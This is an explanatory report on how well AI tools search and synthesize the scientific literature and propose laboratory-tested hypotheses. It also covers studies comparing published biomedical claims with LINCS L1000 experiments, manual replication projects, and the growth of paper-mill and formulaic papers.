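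Researchers can measure how much searching the literature helps a model by asking it the same questions with and without search. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety evaluation of a new language model, scores on questions about specific biology papers were much higher with access to the search tool PaperQA2. But the evaluators had loaded the tool with the papers that contained the answers, so the right paper was easier to find than it would be in the whole literature. In a similar test of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, described in *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), retrieved papers improved scores on tasks that depend on the literature, but scores fell by 2.3 and 1.3 points on questions that required looking up an entry in a biological database.

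A model may not use the papers it retrieves. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* warns that a summary may reflect the training data instead of the retrieved papers. A citation is weak evidence that the model used the cited paper. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of GPT-4o with web search in which the sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements. It also cites research on the inner workings of one model, which found that attaching a citation was a separate process from drawing a statement from the cited passage. Readers therefore have to check the source, but this takes much less time than finding it themselves.

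### Tests against human experts

The best-known early comparison of these systems with people used models from 2024, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. The nine people tested had doctorates in biology or a related science or were working toward one. Each had about a week to answer a share of the questions, could use any online tool and their institution's subscriptions, and earned $3 to $12 per question as an incentive to answer correctly.

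| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66% | 12% | 22% | 85% |
| People | 68% | 24% | 8% | 74% |

The paper reports the percentages of right answers and PaperQA2's rate of declining, and the other figures follow from them. "Superhuman" in the title refers to the last column. PaperQA2 gave half as many wrong answers as the people did because it declined more often, which is useful in a research assistant. It did not find more right answers. Most of these questions could be answered from one passage, so they did not test whether the system could combine papers.

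The same team tested that by having PaperQA2 write 240 encyclopedia articles about human genes, at an average cost of $4.48 each. Experts checked 375 statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia entries without knowing which was which. Of all the statements checked, cited or not, 13.5% of PaperQA2's had a citation that failed to support them, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. This is a real advantage, but volunteers write Wikipedia, and a specialist's review article would have been a harder standard.

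OpenScholar, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, came closer to that standard. It searches 45 million open-access papers. *OpenScholar* (2024) reports a test on 108 questions that required combining several papers. Experts wrote answers to the questions, and other experts compared these with the system's answers. The judges preferred OpenScholar's answers 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% when it used a much smaller model trained for the purpose.

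A rate of 51% is about even, which is impressive for a small model. But the judges mainly credited OpenScholar with better coverage and organization, and an answer can have both and still contain a false statement. The work appeared in Nature in February 2026. Nature Asia (2026) reported that the developers think such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

Some of these tests have become too easy for newer models. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the multiple-choice questions with ones that models must answer in their own words, and added patents, clinical trials and other sources. Models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the older test. Web search helped them greatly with questions about the main text of papers.

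The models had more trouble with information elsewhere in a paper. They could read a figure or table well when the researchers gave it to them, but did worse when they had to locate it within the whole paper, and worse still when they had to find the paper first. Supplementary files were harder than main text, perhaps because they come in so many formats, and specialized databases were among the hardest sources. A language model with web search might therefore still miss the kind of supplementary table that Watson did not read in its ALS work.

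### Papers that contradict each other

Watson's table of relations had no good way to represent a disagreement. If one abstract reported that gene A raises gene B and another reported that it lowers B, the table recorded both as A acting on B. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to look for disagreements. A language model first extracted the claims from each paper, about 35 on average. PaperQA2 then searched for evidence against each claim and rated the conflict on an 11-point scale.

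In 93 randomly chosen biology papers, the system found an average of 2.34 claims per paper that other papers contradicted. One of these claims concerned LEF1, a protein found in some colorectal tumors. A 2010 study reported that patients whose tumors had more LEF1 lived longer, while a 2011 study reported that they died sooner. The 2010 paper is titled "LEF-1 and TCF4 expression correlate inversely with survival in colorectal cancer", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that patients with more LEF1 died sooner, as the 2011 study reported.

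Experts accepted 70% of a sample of 100 such contradictions, which implies about 1.64 per paper. Skarlinski and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number in the literature, but the experts had seen the system's reasoning and may have been swayed by it. In a second test, experts received only the passages that PaperQA2 had used. They agreed with each other on 75.5% of claims and with the system on 60.4%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that the system was too confident in identifying contradictions. The figure of 1.64 is therefore better treated as a rough estimate than as a lower bound.

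Finding a contradiction between two papers doesn't establish which one is wrong, or whether either is. The system flagged a 1985 claim that a certain protein occurs only in the fluid inside human connective-tissue cells, because later studies had found it in other parts of cells. The 1985 paper may have been a reasonable account of what its methods could detect. Still, finding such pairs is useful, and nobody could do it by hand for the whole literature.

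### A search for 102 articles

Some developers make much larger claims for automated reviews. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, cite a group that says it reproduced 12 Cochrane reviews (rigorous summaries of medical evidence) in two days instead of 12 work-years, but they add that the quality of such fast reviews is open to question. To check one properly, someone needs to know in advance what a complete review should contain.

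Al Kalbani and colleagues had such a case in meteorology. The Spanish plume is a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. In 2025, one of the team published a review based on 102 articles that use the exact phrase "Spanish plume", which he and his coauthors had found and classified by hand. In July and August 2026, the team asked five general-purpose AI tools to find the same literature, without giving them the review.

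| Tool | Articles found, of 102 | With a university library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 | Not tested |

Together the five tools found 57 articles and missed 45. Gemini's report gave a total of 35 articles but named only 16, so its true number may be higher. The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward and 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Individual tools found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume at length.

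Access explains much of this. When the researchers signed in to the university's subscriptions, Codex found nearly twice as many articles and Claude Code more than five times as many. Besides paywalls, the tools encountered blocks on automated use. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked requests from Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before login. Codex could access the site and found eight. Google Scholar also interrupted both tools with checks for automated use. Logging in opened the subscriptions but also got the tools past some of these blocks, so the test cannot separate the two effects.

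The number of results also depended on the search engine. Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which also searches the body of articles, returned 183. One journal's older articles exist online only as scanned images, so no text search can find the phrase in them.

Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents, so the tools did not have to search for them. Codex and Claude Code copied quotations exactly, while NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations. All three recognized the 18 articles that discuss the plume substantially, but they also put many articles that mention it only in passing in that category. Claude Code did this with 40% of the passing mentions, NotebookLM with 77% and Codex with 79%.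 A tool that makes this mistake will overstate how much evidence there is on a subject.

Finally, each of the three tools wrote a synthesis, and two experts scored these without knowing which tool had written which. Both found the texts largely accurate but rated them lower for insight. NotebookLM described the literature as showing "absolute consensus" on one theme, although the instructions had forbidden calling anything a consensus without evidence. Another synthesis error came from several later articles, which the tool had read correctly, that describe the plume as moist. The original 1968 definition describes it as warm, dry air above a moist layer.

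The low scores for insight may partly reflect the instructions, which penalized unsupported statements and never asked for interpretation. The experts also disagreed a good deal. The one who had led the original review gave Claude Code's synthesis an average of 4.32 out of 5, while the other gave it 2.82. The team ran each tool only once, on one topic outside biomedicine. The effect of the library login is the most reliable result, because it was very large for both tools the team tested.

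### Ideas that scientists tested in the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist develops hypotheses as well as answering questions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how copies of the language model Gemini perform different tasks. Some search the literature and generate hypotheses, others criticize or improve the hypotheses, and another compares them in pairs. The hypothesis that wins a comparison gains points, as in chess ratings.

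The ratings rose as the system used more computing time on a problem. But a language model judged the contests, so the rise shows that later hypotheses were more persuasive to a language model and is little evidence of whether they were true. In a small test on 11 research problems, human experts ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a system ranked at random would average 2.5.

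Laboratory tests are better evidence. The table covers two of Google's collaborations, on leukemia and liver fibrosis, and one project by FutureHouse. FutureHouse's system, Robin, searches the literature with tools derived from PaperQA2.

| Problem and system | Ideas proposed | Who chose what to test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia, approved drugs (Co-Scientist) | 30 shortlisted | Oncologists chose five | Three worked in cell cultures |
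| Leukemia, drugs without earlier evidence (Co-Scientist) | A ranked list of unreported length | Experts chose three | One worked in cell cultures |
| Liver fibrosis (Co-Scientist) | Three types of drug target | Experts accepted the top three | Two worked in miniature livers |
| Macular degeneration, first round (Robin) | 30 | Researchers took the top five | They followed up one |
| Macular degeneration, second round (Robin) | At least 10 | Researchers tested 10 | One had the strongest effect |

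For the first leukemia test, Gottweis and colleagues limited Co-Scientist to 2,300 approved drugs. One of the three that worked, binimetinib, slowed most of the leukemia cell lines at very low concentrations. But doctors had already tried it against this leukemia in a clinical trial, where it had limited benefit in patients whose disease had come back or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist's new proposal was to use it earlier, in patients who had not yet been treated, but cell cultures cannot test whether that would help them.

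The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. The successful one was KIRA6, which blocks a protein called IRE1α. Other researchers had already explored that protein as a target in this leukemia, but not with KIRA6. The drug reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in one leukemia cell line and at 180 nanomolar in non-leukemic control cells. Two other leukemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug harmed the control cells at lower concentrations than it harmed those leukemia cells.

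Neither experiment tested drugs from the bottom of Co-Scientist's list or drugs that oncologists had picked without it. Many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish, so without these comparisons it is hard to tell how much the system contributed. The p53 study of Watson's ranking, by contrast, tested kinases from both ends of the list. Experts also picked from Co-Scientist's suggestions, so the success rates reflect both the system's choices and theirs.

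Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, compared Co-Scientist's suggestions with a scientist's. They asked the system which of the proteins that control how cells package and read their DNA might be involved in fibrosis, the buildup of scar tissue. It suggested three types, and one of the scientists chose two others after reviewing the literature. The team tested drugs against all five in tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells.

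Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced fibrosis, while drugs against the scientist's two targets did not. With so few targets, this could easily be luck. If two of the five targets work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time. The researchers also added the drugs at the same time as the substance that causes fibrosis, so the experiment tested prevention, whereas most patients already have scarring.

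The leading drug was vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it for liver fibrosis, but they also cite studies in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. Ning Ding and colleagues had already proposed the other successful target, BRD4, in a 2015 PNAS paper titled "BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis". Co-Scientist picked promising leads from the literature, and the new experiments strengthen the case for them in human tissue.

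**Gene transfer between bacteria.** Google's third collaboration tested whether Co-Scientist could reach a conclusion that scientists had reached but not yet published. Researchers at Imperial College London had studied pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes and occur in many species of bacteria. They had found that these pieces enter new species by using the tails of different phages, viruses that infect bacteria. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched this finding.

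The match is impressive, though the system had help from the literature. Several of the same researchers had reported in Cell Host & Microbe in 2023 that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread. According to New Scientist, Co-Scientist had that paper, and José Penadés, who co-led the research, said that everything had already been published, but in different pieces. This is the kind of discovery Swanson had in mind in 1986. The researchers could confirm the link at once because they had already done the experiments.

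Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and can miss earlier work behind paywalls. It also has access to few negative results. Both gaps can make an old or failed idea look new, so someone with full access to the literature needs to check its assessments of novelty.

**Macular degeneration.** In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the Robin system only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a common cause of blindness. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and suggested a laboratory test. It then searched about 400 papers and listed 30 candidate drugs. The researchers tested the top five, using fluorescent beads in place of the debris, and followed up the compound Y-27632. Robin used the results to suggest more drugs. Of the ten the team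 tested next, ripasudil had the strongest effect.

The estimated size of ripasudil's effect depends on the analysis. Robin calculated that the drug increased the uptake of beads 7.5-fold, while the human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Such data require judgment about which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that people make these choices differently too. Robin can run its analysis ten times and take the consensus, but that will not correct a mistake common to all the runs.

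Most of the links had already been published. Robin's search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps cells from human donors clear debris, and other papers reported that this process is impaired in macular degeneration. Ripasudil acts on the same enzyme as Y-27632, and doctors in Japan use it to treat glaucoma. Scientists had proposed drugs of this type for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. *Liposome Encapsulation Enhances Ripasudil Therapeutic Efficacy Against Proliferative Vitreoretinal Diseases* describes a separate drug screen that picked out ripasudil for scarring in that form. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose such drugs for the dry form because they help cells clear debris.

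That is a chain from A to B to C, as in Swanson's fish oil work. Robin supplied both the mechanism and a way to test it, while Watson's kinase ranking included neither. Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, told The Scientist (*An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*) that people on Twitter had called the idea "obvious in retrospect", which he took as a sign that they believed it.

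The claims became more cautious between the preprint and the version that Nature published in May 2026. The preprint announced "a novel treatment", while the Nature abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), describes "promising therapeutic candidates". The evidence improved over the same period. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the published work includes tests in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue and usually behave more like cells in the body than long-lived laboratory lines do. Trials in patients would be needed to show whether ripasudil slows the loss of sight.

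## How often do published claims agree with independent experiments?

Two large studies compared published claims with independent experiments from a US government program in which robots measured how thousands of drugs and genes affect cultured cells. Where these experiments showed a consistent effect, claims from a single paper matched its direction about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Claims that several separate groups had reported matched more often. Scientists who repeat published experiments by hand often confirm fewer than half of them, though each project defines success differently.

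### The LINCS L1000 experiments

The program is the Library of Integrated Network-Based Cellular Signatures (LINCS), funded by the US National Institutes of Health. In its L1000 experiments, researchers at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts give cultured human cells a drug, or alter one of their genes, and then measure how active other genes have become. Cells copy a gene into messenger RNA to use it, so more of that RNA means more activity. By the late 2010s, L1000 had produced 1.3 million gene-activity profiles for about 42,000 drugs and genetic changes.

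Each measurement is a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which a gene's activity differs from the baseline. A large positive score means the drug raised the gene's activity, a large negative score means the drug lowered it, and a score near zero means the drug had no visible effect.

The robots measure the same genes for every drug, whether or not anyone expects an effect, and the program releases all the results, including those that show no effect. Publication bias therefore cannot affect the data the way it affects journals.

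### Fifty-one thousand claims about drugs

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans compared L1000 with the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, where human curators record what papers report about chemicals and genes. One entry is that benzo(a)pyrene lowers the activity of the gene SLC22A3. Because the curators read the papers themselves, misreading should explain little of any disagreement.

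The database held 239,713 claims that a chemical raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. L1000 experiments had tested 51,292 of them, which came from 3,363 papers. A search found no mention of L1000 in those papers. The tested claims average about 15 per paper, so many are probably entries in long lists of affected genes rather than a paper's main finding.

Of the claims, 89% had support from only one paper. Published findings agreed on the direction of the effect 93% of the time, and agreement was 94% among claims with support from at least two papers. But in the L1000 experiments, only 41% of the same effects held up across different cells, doses and times.

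Danchev and colleagues suspect that scientists choose and interpret results to fit what others have reported, and don't publish the rest. That may well be true, but the gap between 93% and 41% overstates the problem, and they acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable. The claims they selected all reported an increase or a decrease, so two papers could disagree only about direction, while the L1000 experiments could also show no consistent effect.

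To compare the claims with the experiments, the team combined all of L1000's z-scores for a drug and a gene:

$$Z=\frac{z_1+z_2+\dots+z_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of combinations of cell type, dose and time, and half of the claims had 49 or more. A claim counted as replicated if $Z$ had the right sign, however small $Z$ was. For a baseline, the team shuffled the experimental results among the claims 100,000 times and counted how often the signs matched by chance.

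Overall, 55.6% of claims matched the L1000 results, against 50.3% expected by chance. Where the effect in L1000 was inconsistent, claims matched barely more often than chance (52.2% against 50.1%). Danchev and colleagues set those cases aside because an unstable effect is a poor test of a claim. They used the remaining 21,181 claims to test whether claims supported by more papers matched more often. The table shows how much more often than chance each group matched. The second column counts all the claims in each group, including those set aside.

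| Support in the literature | Claims | Average number of supporting papers | Matches relative to chance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 325 | 6.9 | +45.5% | +21.8% to +74.2% |
| High | 1,083 | 3.3 | +34.5% | +20.2% to +50.3% |
| Moderate | 3,743 | 2.0 | +16.2% | +9.8% to +22.9% |
| Low | 46,064 | 1.0 | +19.0% | +16.9% to +21.2% |
| Not supported (most papers disagree) | 77 | 1.3 | −28.9% | −61.9% to +16.7% |

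Claims with low support had a match rate of 60.1%, which is 19% higher than a baseline of about 50%. The 19.0% reported for these claims is that relative increase, not the percentage that replicated.

Danchev and colleagues nevertheless write that the figure is consistent with the 11% and 25% success rates from drug companies' attempts to repeat promising studies. Those rates are shares of projects that worked, so the comparison makes sense only if we assume that a share $t$ of claims is sound and always matches, while the others match half the time by luck. The match rate is then $0.5+0.5t$, and a rate of 60.1% gives a $t$ of about 20%.

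The row for moderate support shows that claims backed by two papers agreed with experiments no more often, to any detectable degree, than claims backed by one. Requiring two mentions helped Reach mainly by removing misreadings, but here the reading was already good. The benefit began at about three papers, and fewer than 3% of the claims had that much support.

For claims that eventually gained high or very high support, the first paper alone matched L1000 72.0% of the time, compared with 60.1% for claims that stayed with a single paper, so the additional papers did not necessarily cause the improvement. Other groups may have tried to build on the weaker claims, failed, and published nothing. If so, the absence of a second paper is mild evidence against a claim. A system restricted to published text cannot distinguish a claim that nobody followed up from one that several laboratories tried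 and dropped without publishing.

### Confirmation by the same people

Two papers that share an author are not independent tests of a claim. In the drug data, pairs of findings from papers that shared an author agreed on direction 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs from papers that did not. Findings from separate teams thus disagreed about ten times as often.

Danchev and colleagues measured a claim's social independence as one minus the average overlap in authors between each pair of papers about it. The overlap is the number of authors on both papers divided by the number on either. Suppose Alice and Bob write one paper, Alice and Carol another, and Dan and Eve a third. The first two papers share one of three authors, an overlap of 0.33, and the other two pairs share none. The average overlap is 0.11, so the claim's social independence is 0.89. The team did the same calculation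 for the papers' methods and the earlier work they cited.

Another measure, *centralization*, was high when a few people had written most of the papers about a claim and many others had each contributed once. For this part of the study, the team used 2,493 claims with more than one supporting paper and a consistent effect in L1000. Each measure ran from 0 to 1, and the table compares the odds of a match at 0 and at 1.

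| Measure | Odds of matching L1000, highest value relative to lowest |
|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.2 |
| Independence of authors | 6.3 |
| Independence of methods | 6.3 |
| Independence of cited work | 5.5 |
| Centralization | 0.36 |

If a claim with completely overlapping authors had a 50% chance of matching, an odds ratio of 6.3 would give a claim with completely separate authors an 86% chance. Few claims are at either extreme. The figure for support is also very uncertain, with an interval from 9 to 59.

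A well-supported claim that came entirely from a centralized community had about the same predicted chance of replicating as a claim from a single paper. For claims with many papers, the predicted chance was about 45% higher if a decentralized community had produced those papers. Centralization can begin with the first confirmation. For 117 of 295 well-supported claims, the first paper to confirm the claim shared an author with the original, and those claims went on to have more centralized communities. Danchev and colleagues suggest that outsiders may be reluctant to enter a subject that one group of researchers already occupies.

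It is harder to say which kind of independence matters, because people who publish together also tend to use the same methods and cite the same papers. When the team put all the measures into one model, support and centralization accounted for most of the effect of the others. The data are also observational. A drug with a large, obvious effect is easy to confirm, so it may attract more separate groups and also match L1000 more often. The team adjusted for how much each effect varied between conditions, which only partly solves this problem.

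### Claims that software had read

The second study, *Detecting signal from science* (Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2020), took its claims from software instead of human curators. Two programs, GeneWays and Literome, had searched abstracts for claims that one gene raises or lowers the activity of another. GeneWays analyzes sentences with a grammar written for biomedical prose, and about 95% of its extractions are correct. Literome covers more papers, but only about 25% of its extractions are correct.

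They left out the body of each paper because claims there often repeat somebody else's finding. For experimental data, they used L1000 tests in which researchers had made cells overproduce one gene's product and measured the activity of the other genes.

Neither set of claims recorded that a gene had no effect. Where GeneWays found a negated statement, Belikov and colleagues treated it as the opposite claim, so "A does not raise B" became "A lowers B". Only about 4% of GeneWays claims were negated, so this caused few errors, but it shows how completely null results are lost between the laboratory and the database. Both sets also leaned towards positive claims, which made up, on average, 75% of the claims about an interaction in GeneWays and 98% in Literome, whereas the L1000 results were spread evenly on both sides of zero.

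The abstracts' claims had almost no correlation with the L1000 measurements, but the correlation was higher for interactions that more papers had covered.

| Minimum number of claims about the interaction | GeneWays interactions | GeneWays correlation | Literome interactions | Literome correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 6,825 | 0.048 | 25,411 | −0.004 |
| 2 | 921 | 0.107 | 3,080 | 0.032 |
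| 4 | 466 | 0.169 | 1,413 | 0.059 |
| 6 | 294 | 0.170 | 868 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 215 | 0.210 | 613 | 0.068 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.21, means that the claims account for only about 4% of the variation in the experimental results. Literome's highest correlation, 0.068 from 613 interactions, could be due to chance. Literome's misreadings explain some of the difference between the programs. Its lack of negative claims also contributes, because claims that nearly all point the same way vary too little to correlate strongly with the experimental results. GeneWays has 95% precision, so misreading cannot explain much of its mismatch with the experiments. Most of that mismatch must come from the papers, from L1000, or from real differences between the two kinds of experiment.

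Literome extracted 150 claims about TP53, the gene for p53, acting on the gene CDKN1A. An expert judged every one incorrect or ambiguous, so the team excluded them. Cancer biologists have firmly established that p53 switches on CDKN1A, so the errors presumably came from the extraction rather than the papers. Without the expert's check, this interaction would have looked like one of the best documented in the collection. The final Literome analysis used only 2,720 claims, so including these 150 could have noticeably affected the results.

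### What predicts a correct claim

Belikov and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict the L1000 results from information about the claims and the people who made them. They tested the models on interactions left out of the training. The scores are AUCs, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | GeneWays | Literome |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether L1000 shows any clear effect | 0.58 | 0.54 |
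| Given a clear effect, predict whether a claim has its direction right | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Predict whether the effect is positive or negative | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The models were barely better than guessing at the first task, which matters most to a scientist deciding whether to pursue a lead. The most useful clue was how many other genes the first gene was already thought to control. The models did much better on the second task, but it covered only interactions for which L1000 had shown a clear effect. These were 580 GeneWays interactions and 1,090 Literome interactions, less than a tenth of those the team had matched.

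The best predictor of whether a claim had the direction right was the size of the cluster of related published interactions around it. Neighboring findings may limit which answers are possible, and competition from others studying related interactions may make scientists more careful. Claims were also more likely to be right if scientists had studied the interaction for many years, or if several separate communities had studied it. They were more likely to be wrong if one community had written most of the papers, or if the papers shared authors, institutions and references.

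Belikov and colleagues found that journal prestige and university rank did not help predict whether a claim was correct, but Danchev and colleagues found that claims in prominent journals replicated somewhat more often. Danchev and colleagues measured prominence with a score for the whole journal, which rises with the number of articles it publishes, while Belikov and colleagues used a score for the average article. Neither result justifies giving a claim much extra weight because it appeared in a famous journal.

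The third task was to combine all the claims about an interaction, weighting each by its estimated chance of being correct. A simpler model, which used facts about the interaction without estimating whether individual claims were correct, did about as well. The study is therefore good evidence about which circumstances accompany correct claims, but weaker evidence that weighting individual claims improves the final answer.

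When the team also simulated scientists spreading their attention more evenly, its models correctly identified the direction of more interactions. The team writes that scientists are currently more likely to replicate a popular claim for the hundredth time than an unpopular one for the second time.

Nature Machine Intelligence published the final version of the work in 2022 with a commentary by Amaral, *A cautionary tale from the machine scientist*. Amaral argued that adding up the evidence for and against a claim cannot settle it, because social and institutional factors influence which claims scientists test and which results they publish. Amaral thought the main lesson was more about the value of independent tests than about helping scientists keep up with their reading.

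The two studies are not fully independent of each other, because Rzhetsky and Evans co-wrote both and both check claims against L1000 experiments. A study by a different group, using different experiments, would better test the finding that independence matters.

### Why a mismatch need not mean a false claim

L1000 measures messenger RNA in cultured cells. It cannot detect whether one protein attaches a phosphate to another, so it could not have tested Watson's predictions about p53. It also cannot show whether a drug helps a patient. Even for messenger RNA, a paper and L1000 can disagree and both be right, because the paper's experiment may have used liver tissue instead of a line of cancer cells, a higher dose, or a wait of a week instead of a day.

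Many of the values are also estimates. L1000 measures 978 "landmark" genes and uses them to predict the activity of about 12,000 others, according to *Benchmarking causal reasoning algorithms for gene expression-based compound mechanism of action analysis*. *A network-based trans-omics approach for predicting synergistic drug combinations* describes the measurements as highly reproducible and comparable to standard RNA sequencing, and states that the method can infer 81% of the genes it does not measure.

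A drug's effect can be hard to reproduce if it is weak, even when RNA is measured reliably. In *Evaluation of connectivity map shows limited reproducibility in drug repositioning*, Lim and Pavlidis (2021) compared L1000 with the older database it replaced. They searched the new database for the pattern of gene activity that a drug had produced in the old one, expecting the same drug to rank near the top. It did so 17% of the time. Stronger effects were more reproducible, and their strength depended on the dose and on how responsive the cells were. Even within each database, repeated tests of the same drug often disagreed about which genes it changed.

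Danchev and colleagues reply that L1000 can contain errors as long as it is free of the social pressures that affect journals. This is a good defense of their comparisons between groups of claims, because random errors in L1000 make well-supported and poorly supported claims look more alike. The true difference is therefore probably larger than the one they found.

It is not a good defense of the absolute rates. Suppose L1000 gets the direction of a real effect right with probability $q$, and a share $t$ of claims is sound:

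$$\text{match rate}=t\,q+\tfrac12(1-t)$$

If L1000 were perfect ($q=1$), a match rate of 60.1% would imply that about 20% of single-paper claims are sound. That share rises to 34% if $q$ is 0.8, and to about half if $q$ is 0.7. Nobody knows the right value of $q$ for these claims, so the L1000 studies support a ranking of claims much better than any estimate of how much of the literature is false.

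### Repeating the experiments by hand

A direct way to check a paper is to repeat its experiment as closely as possible. This is slow, so replication projects cover dozens of experiments instead of thousands of claims. Brian Nosek, a psychologist who has led several such projects, worked with cancer biologists to repeat 50 experiments on animals and human cells. The New York Times (2026) reported that fewer than half of the results held up. The project, which finished in 2021, judged each result by several criteria, such as whether the new result was statistically significant and whether its size was close to the original's. Where the original experiment had found an effect, the new effect was typically 85% smaller.

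The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported similar problems in 2025. A network of laboratories repeated 47 experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers. Each experiment used a test of cell survival, a measurement of RNA or a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. Between 15% and 45% replicated, depending on which of five definitions of success one applies, so a percentage quoted without its definition means little. Effects were on average about 60% larger in the original papers than in the replications.

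Published claims about the immune system of fruit flies appear more reliable. Biologists in that field reviewed 400 papers from 1959 to 2011 and searched for later work relevant to each of 1,006 major claims. They counted a claim as verified if later experiments supported the conclusion, even by another method, which is an easier standard to meet than repeating the original experiment. About 60% of the claims were verified, usually by a different laboratory, and published work had contradicted only 31.

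Nobody had followed up another 285 claims, and the biologists arranged new experiments on 45 of these. They chose 31 because they looked suspicious, and all 31 failed. They chose the other 14 because they were easy to test, and seven of those failed too. These 14 are a small, non-random sample, so the true failure rate for unsuspicious claims could be well below or above half. Still, the results show that a lack of published contradictions does not make a claim reliable. A program that looks for contradictions would have found none for these claims, and would have had no reason to treat them differently from claims that later work had supported.

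The same exercise gives no reason to put more trust in claims from prestigious journals. Claims in Science, Nature and Cell turned out wrong more often than those in less prestigious journals (12.9% against 5.8%), although the difference became too uncertain to rely on after adjustment for the authors' universities and other factors. Biologists also try to check papers in famous journals more often, so they are more likely to catch errors there.

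*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the newest large project, which retested 274 claims from 164 papers. It covers the social and behavioral sciences, so it is useful here only for comparison. The new tests gave a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151 claims (55%). Most of the new tests were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time, so small samples can explain few of the failures.

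The project, called SCORE, began in 2019, after an official at DARPA wondered whether artificial intelligence could predict which studies to trust. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems from the project that tried to predict how experts would rate a claim's chances of replicating. One simulated a betting market, and others looked at features of the paper or the structure of its argument. They matched the experts' ratings modestly well, but they failed to distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not. The developers had only a limited number of replications to work with, so the failure may be due as much to that shortage as to the methods.

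### The supply of weak papers

Most of the papers in the L1000 and replication studies came from scientists who were trying to find something out, but an increasing number of papers come from *paper mills*. These companies produce papers to order, often with invented data, and sell authorship. Many of the papers describe what a little-known gene does in cancer cells, because a writer can change the gene and the type of cancer and reuse much of the text. Such papers are especially harmful to software like KnIT because its rankings are easiest to distort for genes with few abstracts.

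Nobody knows how many paper-mill papers exist, because estimates depend on detecting them. Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues estimated in PNAS in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill products was doubling every year and a half, while the total number of papers was doubling about every 15 years. If both trends continued for a decade, paper-mill output would grow about a hundredfold and the whole literature 1.6-fold. Some of the apparent growth may come from better detection.

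For a 2026 BMJ paper, Baptiste Scancar, Adrian Barnett and colleagues trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles, then used it to look for similar ones among 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged about 261,000, or nearly 10%, and the share rose over time. Similar wording does not prove fraud. If the model wrongly flagged 4% of honest papers, about 100,000 of the flagged papers would be false positives, which would still leave well over 100,000 suspicious cancer papers.

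A paper can also use real data and still be nearly worthless. Information for Practice's *Low-quality papers based on public health data are flooding the scientific literature* (2025) summarizes an analysis of papers based on five large public health databases. Thousands of them were formulaic and poor in quality. The analysts thought the papers might come from people mass-producing them with language models, or from paper mills.

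The best-documented case involves NHANES, a US survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and blood tests. A typical formulaic paper takes one factor from the survey, such as a substance in the blood, and one condition, such as depression, and reports that the two are associated. In a 2025 PLOS Biology paper, Tulsi Suchak, Matt Spick and colleagues counted 341 such papers. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 by early October.

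The method produces false findings even if every calculation is correct. With 100 factors and 20 conditions, there are 2,000 possible pairs. If none were truly related, about 100 would still pass the usual 5% test, and each could become a paper. Suchak and colleagues examined 28 of the papers that linked a single factor to depression. After they corrected for the number of factors tested, only 13 of the 28 associations remained statistically significant. Most diseases also have many causes that act together, so even a real association with one factor may explain little.

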